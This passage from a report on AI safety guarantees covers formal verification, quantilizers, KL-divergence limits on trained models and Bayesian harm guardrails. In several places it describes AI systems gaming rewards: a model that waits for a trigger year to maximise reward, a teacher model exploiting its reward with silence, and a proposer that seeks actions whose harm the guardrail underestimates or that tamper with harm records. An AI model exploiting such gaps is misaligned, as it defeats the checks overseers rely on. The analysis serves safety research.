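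Omohundro would handle such cases by verifying the servers too, so that no request can damage them. This would work for servers that people replace with verified ones. He accepts that the transition will be difficult, that older systems will remain vulnerable during it, and that an AI operating outside the verified infrastructure is a potentially huge problem. He also agrees that a proof can't prevent physical failures. Engineers can only limit how likely they are and how much damage they cause. The critics accept that verified software is useful and want people to keep developing it.

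In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, criticises the proposals. He first objects that even a small model, with a few billion weights, is far larger than anything verification tools can usefully handle. This objection applies to verifying a whole language model, but not to checking each action the model proposes, as in the dam example.

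His second objection applies to both. A world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather researchers spent that time listing possible dangers and asking directly why each would or wouldn't happen. He thinks proving that DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

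Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Ordinary code probably won't match neural networks at the tasks they do best, so people will keep using neural networks for those tasks. A few lines of code can also turn a tool that only answers questions into an agent, by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. He still wants formal verification to be used as one of several approaches.

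### ARIA changes course

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple led at first. Its 2024 thesis aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying "gatekeeper" like the checker at the dam.

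In November 2025 the agency dropped the phase in which a dedicated team would have developed AI models to do this work. Dalrymple explains the decision in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the needed skills anyway, so a dedicated team would be much less useful. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues the programme would probably choose none of the applicants, and the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once.

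The £18 million set aside for that phase went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In the thesis of May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives a second reason for the new direction. International agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient.

Cybersecurity now comes first. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which once used dedicated wires but now often run over the internet. ARIA says it widened the range of uses because results come sooner in information technology, which matters if AI is about to change society quickly, and because the tools could help people oversee AI systems that carry out long research projects.

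These reasons do not include a finding that world models are impossible. The programme still hopes to reach energy grids, medical devices and supply chains, and the tools it funds are meant to describe uncertain physical systems. But it has started where the critics expected proofs to work best, since a firewall has an exact description and engineers can state what it should let through.

Ammann suggests that proofs about some scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A proof could then help modelers by showing that an epidemic model doesn't contradict itself or the evidence put into it, but it wouldn't show that the epidemic will follow the model.

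### What cheaper proofs change

Proofs of this kind have been rare mainly because they take so much work. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, verifying a million-line program would take nearly 1,300 person-years. The real figure would probably be higher because, as Ammann notes, the effort of proving software correct has tended to scale poorly with its size.

AI is likely to greatly reduce this labor. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of MetaMath's theorems in 2020 and a Meta system proved 82.6% in 2022. By 2026, AI could also carry out long programming projects on its own. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The test didn't involve proving the code correct, but she expects AI to do the same for proofs. If the labor fell a thousandfold,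 the million-line program would need little more than one person-year.

The checker makes it safe to accept this help. According to ARIA's interview, the checker also gives AI developers a better way to train models. A model in training may learn to pass a set of tests without doing the task properly, which researchers call *reward hacking*. This is much harder with a proof, because the proof has to cover every case.

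However, making proofs easier to produce doesn't improve their premises. At the dam, an AI could prove a new plan safe every second, but the figure of 50 cubic metres per second would still have to come from people who study the river.

The specification becomes more important too. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list trivially meets it, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. This mistake is easy to notice in a sorting program, but the top-level specification of seL4 has about 4,900 lines, and one for a system that manages a hospital might need far more. An AI that searches hard for the program that meets a specification using the fewest resources is likely to find whatever the specification leaves out.

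Ammann therefore expects that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the surrounding assumptions. Her programme is paying for tools to help people examine both, for example by showing them unusual cases that a specification allows. AI may help find these cases, but a person still has to decide whether each one is acceptable. How much the programme can use help from AI systems that may not be reliable or share its aims is another question it lists as open. A checker protects people from a false proof by such a system, but not from a misleading specification that the system helped to write.

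## Keeping a system close to trusted behaviour

A developer who can't specify everything that counts as harm can still require an AI system to act much like trusted people. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Several theorems limit how far a system may depart from a *reference policy*, such as a model of what people would do, while pursuing a goal. The reference policy replaces a definition of harm, so the guarantee depends on how safe that policy is.

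### Choosing from the best one per cent

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to order medicines cheaply. A system that only minimises the price may choose an order that endangers patients, because the price leaves out most of what the hospital cares about. Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* as a compromise. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer takes a reference distribution of actions, ranks them by how well they serve the stated goal, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If the reference is the behaviour of experienced pharmacists and q is 0.01, the system picks at random from the cheapest 1% of the orders they would place.

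Let D(a) be the probability that the reference takes action a. The top 1% of actions have a total probability of 0.01 under D. The quantilizer always chooses from them, so it multiplies their probabilities by 100 and never takes any other action. In general, its probability Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. If each action has a cost c(a) that is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the reference's. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 times the reference's. The bound holds for every possible cost function, so nobody has to specify the costs.

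If pharmacists place a dangerous order once in a million times, the quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000. The real rate could be that high, because dangerous orders may be among the cheapest. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm serves the goal better. Any such strategy can raise an action's probability at most 100-fold, and the quantilizer already raises the probability of the best actions by that much.

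One objection to systems that settle for a good result is that they might get it by building a second system that maximises. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if the reference behaviour hardly ever includes building such a system.

Picking the best of n samples from the reference gives a similar guarantee. An action can be picked only if it is among the samples, which happens with probability at most n × D(a). With 12 samples, no action becomes more than 12 times as likely as it was under the reference.

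### How safe the reference has to be

To show that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes a catastrophe at most once in a billion actions, the developer must know that the reference causes one at most once in 100 billion. Showing this by observation with 95% confidence would take about 300 billion actions without a catastrophe. If one in a hundred of the reference's actions is catastrophic, the bound is 100% and offers no protection.

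Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines a weaker premise, which requires only that the reference's average implicit reward be no lower than some number −k. The implicit reward covers everything the designer wants but leaves out of the stated goal. A reference can meet this requirement and still sometimes do serious harm. Suppose 99% of the pharmacists' orders bring an unstated benefit worth 10, and the cheapest 1% do unstated harm worth 990. The average is zero, so the reference looks acceptable, but the quantilizer picks from the harmful 1% every time. Carey proves that only plain imitation has a guarantee if the unstated benefits have no upper limit.

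He also tried quantilizers on three simple games. In one, video pinball, a system trained to maximise the score can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. By the designer's own measure, the quantilizers did better than score maximisers in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation in only one, and in pinball, the only game where the guarantee applies, they did somewhat worse than imitation. They had learned from a limited number of human games and only approximated a true quantilizer.

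A long series of decisions weakens the bound further. If a system quantilizes ten decisions separately with q = 0.01, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely as under the reference. If the harms from separate decisions add up, the total still rises at most 100-fold. But ten orders that are each harmless might together supply everything needed to make a poison. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for sequences of decisions, but assumes that harms are independent. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this assumption, though the system then gets less improvement from each decision.

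The theorem therefore only transfers safety from the reference to the quantilizer, and weakens it by a factor of up to 1/q. This is still useful, since people know much more about how pharmacists behave than about how a new AI system will behave, and the maximum loss is known in advance.

### A budget for divergence

Developers of language models use a different measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained policy P and a reference R, it is

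KL(P‖R) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/R(y))

where y ranges over the possible responses. It is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become. The unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

Suppose an event has probability p under the reference and x under the trained model, and the divergence is K nats. If we only distinguish whether the event happens, the divergence can't increase, so

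K ≥ x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p))

The sum x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) is never below −ln 2, and −(1 − x) ln(1 − p) is never negative. Therefore K ≥ x ln(1/p) − ln 2, which gives

x ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

For K = 10 and p = 10⁻⁹, the limit is 10.69/20.72, or about 52%. This limit is nearly exact, since a model that causes the one-in-a-billion event 51% of the time and otherwise follows the reference stays within the budget of 10 nats.

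Ten nats looks small because making an event of probability p certain takes ln(1/p) nats, which grows very slowly as p shrinks. An event a thousand times rarer takes only 6.9 nats more. Over a response of 500 tokens, 10 nats is only 0.02 nats per token. Keeping the probability of the one-in-a-billion event below one in a million would require a limit of about six millionths of a nat for the whole response.

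A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, the natural logarithm of 100, and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to at most one in ten million. Another policy with the same divergence could raise it to about 25%. The quantilizer limits the increase for each action, whereas a limit on KL divergence restricts only an average, so a policy can use all the allowed divergence on one rare act.

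### The penalty used in training

In reinforcement learning, a system tries many responses and training makes those with high rewards more likely. Developers usually don't set a fixed budget for divergence. They subtract β × KL from the average reward, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes the same objective for rewards based on human preferences and for automatic checks of correctness. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this objective:

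P(y) is proportional to R(y) × exp(reward(y)/β)

The penalty doesn't forbid any response that the reference could produce. Suppose β is 0.1 and a harmful response has probability 10⁻⁹ under the reference but earns 2 points more reward than every other response. Its odds rise by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the model gives it about 33% of the time. If the advantage is 3 points, the model almost always gives that response.

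The penalty gives a much better bound if the reward is limited. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy makes no response more than e^(1/β) times as likely as under the trusted system. For β = 0.1 that is a factor of about 22,000, so a one-in-a-billion response stays below about one in 45,000. For β = 0.02 the factor is 5 × 10²¹, which is so large that the bound gives no protection. The formula also describes the exact optimum, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that many training algorithms only approximate this objective.

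### Extreme errors in the reward

Rewards for language models often come from a *reward model*, a second network that predicts how people would rate a response. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write this reward as the response's true value plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a huge error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that, with such errors, some policies get an arbitrarily high average reward even though their divergence from the reference is arbitrarily close to zero and they are no more useful than it.

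Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². Errors above a million then have probability 10⁻¹². A policy that raises this to 10⁻⁵ gains at least 10 points of average reward, and the divergence is only

10⁻⁵ × ln(10⁻⁵/10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.00016 nats

The system behaves like the reference in 99.999% of cases, so its responses are hardly any better. If errors were light-tailed, with a probability e⁻ᵗ of exceeding t, the same strategy would give a KL divergence from the reference of about 10 nats.

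The "catastrophe" in the title is that training achieves nothing useful, which needn't involve a disaster. The theorem shows only that policies that fail this way exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can make true value as high as we like. They doubt that real errors are independent of true value.

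They tested two open reward models, using 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 responses from a Llama model, and found the rewards mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would diverge from the trusted model by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. This is reassuring about those two models, but samples of this size can't reveal one-in-a-billion errors. A developer who caps the reward doesn't have to estimate the tail.

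### When the reference is a guess about people

Even a perfect reward limit doesn't settle what the reference is. A language model trained to predict human text is only an estimate of what people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system can stay close to such an estimate and still behave very differently from people.

Suppose people never take some action, but the predictor gives it a probability of one in a thousand because it has too little data to rule the action out. This is an excellent prediction, since the divergence of the people from the predictor is only 0.001 nats. A system could then make the action certain with a divergence from the predictor of 6.9 nats, but its divergence from the people would be infinite because they never take the action.

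The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that assigns weight to every theory a computer program can express, with more weight for shorter programs. One program might predict people very well. A slightly longer one makes the same predictions until a new event, such as a calendar showing the year 2040, and then predicts that people will do whatever maximises the system's reward. The two programs fit all data from before 2040 equally well, so if the second is 100 bits longer, it keeps at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the first one's weight. A system that waits until 2040 and then maximises its reward therefore diverges from the predictor by at most 100 bits, or 69 nats, over its whole life.

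More training data barely helps. It makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

No real system works like this ideal predictor, so the researchers also ran an experiment. Mixtral, an open language model, played a student, and a system based on the same model played a teacher. The teacher's reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers first tried an ordinary penalty, but it no longer restrained the teacher once the teacher found a strategy with a high enough reward. They then built a network whose divergence could not exceed a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

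With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing too, and the program that rated the replies gave silence a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence from the predictor came at the start, because after a few empty messages the predictor assigned a higher probability to more of them. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only some of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared conversations, it chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat one in 89% of cases, and over the 10-nat one in 85%.

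Ten nats would be enough to imitate this behaviour if people had shown it in at least one of every 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰ is about 22,026). Cohen and colleagues consider even that rate implausibly high for a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. The experiment shows that a real model assigned too much probability to simple behaviour and that training exploited this within a strict budget, though it doesn't confirm the theorem and a silent teacher poses little danger.

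One proposal is a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible theory of how the people behave. If three plausible theories give an action probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0, the reference gives it 0. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true theory is among the plausible ones, a system within 10 nats of this reference is also within 10 nats of the people's behaviour.

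This fixes the transfer from people to the system, but nobody knows how to compute such a reference at a practical scale. The 52% example also still applies. The method rules out acts that people would never commit, but the system could still have an even chance of committing an act that people would commit once in a billion times.

### A bound on harm for each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea of plausible theories to predict harm directly. It proposes a guardrail that checks each action before a system takes it. The guardrail maintains many theories of how the world works and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive. It calculates how probable harm from the action would be under each plausible theory, and blocks the action if the highest of these probabilities exceeds a threshold.

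Suppose three theories have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the chance of harm from an action is 0.1%, 0.2% and 40% under each, respectively. The probability-weighted average is about 4%. The cautious guardrail uses 40%, because the third theory might be true.

The guardrail ranks theories by probability and counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least α times the total for that theory and all those above it. In the example, α = 0.05 keeps all three theories, while α = 0.2 drops the third and lowers the estimate to 0.2%. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the plausible set. The guardrail's estimate is then never below the true chance of harm.

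The premise is that the true theory was on the list from the start with a probability above zero. If that probability is one in a million and we want 99% confidence, α must be below 10⁻⁸. Any theory with even a hundred-millionth of the total probability can then block an action by predicting harm, so the guardrail may block nearly everything.

This happened in a small test using a game with ten possible actions, 1,024 theories and an explosion whenever the reward was too high. For 95% confidence, α had to be below 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average. With high values, explosions were frequent.

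The theories must also be about harm itself. "Harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" predict the same data until the records fail, so earlier data cannot distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories and counting tampering with the records as harm, which could prevent the first instance of tampering.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds a simpler quantity, the probability that a language model's output is harmful. Ordinary sampling rarely finds harmful outputs from a well-trained model, so it usually gives a lower bound of zero. The paper's method steers the model towards harmful outputs and corrects for the steering to get a higher lower bound that is still rigorous. This can show that a model is too dangerous to use, but showing that it is safe would require an upper bound.

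A guardrail for the real world would need far more than 1,024 theories, too many for exact calculation. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the probabilities, and list the effect of its errors as an open problem. A system that proposes actions might learn to find actions whose harm the network underestimates. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes exact probabilities.
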